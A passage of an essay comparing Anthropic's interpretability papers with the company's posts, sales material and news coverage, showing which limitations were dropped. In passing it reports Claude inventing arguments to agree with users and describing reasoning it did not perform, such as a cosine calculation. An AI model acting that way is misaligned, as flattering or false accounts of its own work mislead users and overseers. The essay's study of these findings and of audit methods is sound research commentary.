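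The announcement omits all the main limitations in the companion post. Readers learn instead that the same techniques can adjust features related to crime and deception, and that further research could make AI safer.

News reports were more mixed. Time magazine announced a "breakthrough" and reported that the researchers had changed Claude's behaviour by suppressing features for bias, fraud and manipulation. The paper's main experiments with such features amplified them instead, and suppressing a feature may not prevent the bad behaviour that amplifying it can cause. Time also reported that Olah saw the research as proof of his field's value to AI safety, although the paper, which he co-wrote, states that it "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". The article did include a milder version of that caution, and it warned that most features remained undiscovered.

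*Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (Roose, 2024), the Business Standard's shortened reprint of a *New York Times* story, omits qualifications that the reporter had included. The fuller reprint in the Deccan Herald ends with Olah's warnings that interpretability was far from solved and that the largest models probably contain billions of features. Because of the cuts, the shorter version also wrongly describes Anthropic as one of the first to try the method at all, rather than one of the first to try it on a full-size model.

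The table follows four qualifications from the paper through the two company pages and three news reports, including the longer version of the *Times* story.

| Qualification in the paper | Companion post | Golden Gate Claude announcement | News reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the model's features remain undiscovered | Kept, near the end | Absent | Kept in all three |
| No feature has yet proved useful for safety | Kept, near the end | Replaced by a hope that the work could help | Kept in one |
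| The bridge feature was at ten times its normal maximum | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The training goal is only a proxy for interpretability | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Reporters seem to have relied heavily on the companion post. VentureBeat quoted the post's sentence about the "first ever detailed look" inside a commercial-scale model as if it came from the paper. Jacob Andreas of MIT, the outside expert in the *Times* story, had reviewed a summary of the research. A year later, Frazier, Batson and Patja (2025) promised to discuss "two research papers" in *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works*, a podcast from the law and policy site Lawfare, but gave the titles of two Anthropic posts. If journalists and lawyers read the post rather than the paper, a limitation that appears only in the paper is unlikely to reach the public. However, Axios quoted one limitation that Anthropic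 had left out of its post, the researchers' admission that they couldn't estimate the number of features, "if that's even the right frame!"

### Tracing Claude's thoughts

The attribution-graph papers of March 2025 came with a companion post, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). This time Anthropic put the limitations before the examples, writing that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts, that some of what it shows may come from the tools, and that analyzing each prompt takes a few hours of human effort. Readers therefore got a clearer general warning than in 2024, though the qualifications on particular findings came through less clearly.

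Anthropic summarised three findings at the top of the post. Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages, and "on occasion" it invents an argument to agree with the user. Anthropic stated the other finding without a qualifier: "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". But Lindsey and colleagues had found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether Claude doesn't always plan or their method had missed some of the features. They also inserted planned words into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that such features can control how a line ends, but it doesn't show how often Claude plans without this intervention.

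The Dallas example changed more between the paper and the post. Anthropic wrote in the post that Claude was "combining independent facts to reach its answer rather than regurgitating a memorized response". According to the paper, the two-step route through Texas exists alongside a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The company therefore denied something the researchers had reported, or at least left open, since the shortcut may well be a memorised association.

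Anthropic's post suggested that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active in all three languages. But only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, and English seemed to be the default language for output. The post omits these details. The researchers had used a similar phrase, "universal mental language", but qualified it with "in a sense".

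The researchers were most cautious about safety audits. In the paper, they warned against exaggerating the method's readiness for them, because it was very likely to miss the computation that mattered. In the post, Anthropic wrote that the work "opens up new possibilities for auditing AI systems" and might help with "future refinement". Both statements can be true, but only readers of the paper would learn that an audit that found no problems would be weak evidence of safety.

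Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, reported in Fortune that the company's researchers had resolved key questions about how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work. Lindsey and colleagues had presented their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in one model, but said they couldn't guarantee that these operate elsewhere. Kahn also wrote that Claude makes up its reasoning when a question is easy enough to answer instantly. In Anthropic's example, however, the question was hard. Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, and the researchers found no sign that it had. Kahn may have confused this with another example, in which Claude adds 36 and 59 by one method and describes a different one. But he did explain that the method can't capture how the model shifts its attention between words, an important limitation that the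 post doesn't mention.

In *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo wrote in Time that the researchers could see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active. That is fair for neurons, which researchers can record exactly, but features and circuits come from the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. Perrigo later quoted Anthropic's statement that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and noted that the finding about languages wasn't entirely new.

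| Qualification in the paper | Companion post | Fortune and Time |
|---|---|---|
| The method captures only part of the computation | Kept, before the examples | Kept in both, near the end |
| It gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Absent | Absent |
| Planned rhymes appeared in about half of the poems | Absent | Absent |
| Two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut | Contradicted | Neither covers the example |
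| English is the default for output | Absent | Absent |
| The method would probably miss important safety problems | Absent | Absent |

The most serious omission is probably the one-in-four success rate. Neither reporter mentioned it, though it appears near the start of the paper and would take one sentence to explain. Without it, readers can't tell that the examples are the successes. Headline writers had less room for caution. In VentureBeat's headline, the scientists "expose how AI actually thinks" and discover that it "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies".

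None of this depended on interactive figures. A company could have issued the same posts with a PDF, and the universities in the health study did much the same with journal articles. Golden Gate Claude was different because the public could use it, but it was a product and lacked the graphs and text examples that let readers of the paper question a label.

### From findings to sales and policy

Anthropic made still stronger claims to customers. *Unlocking AI understanding*, its undated information sheet for businesses, describes the 2024 research and Golden Gate Claude. The sheet's "Regulatory Readiness" section states that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model produced a specific output, which would be useful in heavily regulated industries such as finance. The 2024 research had found features but, as Anthropic wrote in its own post, hadn't established how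 the model uses them. The later attribution graphs come closer to an audit trail, but they fail on most prompts. The sheet does say that the research is at an early stage and needs a lot of work to become practical.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used interpretability research to argue for policy in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Much of his argument rests on how little anyone understands AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes his statement that this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", and remarks that his company still kept boasting of more powerful models. Amodei was also optimistic about recent progress. He wanted companies and governments to support interpretability, and he defended export controls on chips partly because they might give the field more time.

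His argument needs interpretability to be both promising and unfinished, so he had less reason than a salesman to hide its limits, but he did have a reason to be optimistic about the timetable. His stated goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. ABS-CBN's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* presented this as a belief that "the key to fully deciphering AI" would be found within two years. But a tool could detect most problems in a model without fully deciphering it. Josh Batson, who worked on the 2025 papers, had made a similar forecast a month earlier, telling Kahn that within a year or two researchers would know more about how these models think than about how people do.

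It is harder to show that particular findings changed any policy. Anthropic's policy staff helped Templeton and colleagues write a two-page summary for policymakers, and the companion post links to a policy memo. In August 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *A Guide to AI Interpretability*, which opens with the question of whether anyone could trace why a healthcare chatbot had reassured a user instead of flagging a serious symptom. A legislator could reasonably ask this, but could not rely on an answer from a method that gives satisfying insight on a quarter of short test prompts. A legislator who had read only the publicity might not know about this limitation.

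### The case for publicity

Publicity may still have done the field more good than harm. Mechanistic interpretability had only a few dozen full-time positions in spring 2024. Templeton and colleagues ended their paper with a job advertisement that described their team of 18 as "growing fast", and Anthropic advertised jobs at the end of both companion posts. A chatbot that kept bringing up a bridge probably reached some talented people who would never have opened a paper on sparse autoencoders. It was memorable enough that ten months later, the software developer Willison introduced the new papers as a follow-up to the research behind "the delightful Golden Gate Claude" in his short post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

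Olah told Perrigo that people disagree about whether AI models understand anything partly because they lack a good way to talk about how the models work, and that specific findings about mechanisms might make the debate less polarised. This seems right if the public version of a finding stays specific. "Claude had features for possible rhymes at the end of the previous line in about half of the poems" would help the debate more than "AI secretly plans ahead".

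Nobody has measured how many researchers or funders the demonstrations attracted, and both groups were moving into AI anyway. There is somewhat better evidence that publicity attracted scrutiny, since outsiders followed up on both the safety-related features reported in 2024 and the rhyme planning reported in 2025. Famous claims are more rewarding to test than obscure ones. However, the tests appeared in forum posts and technical papers, so many people who enjoyed Golden Gate Claude will never have heard of them.
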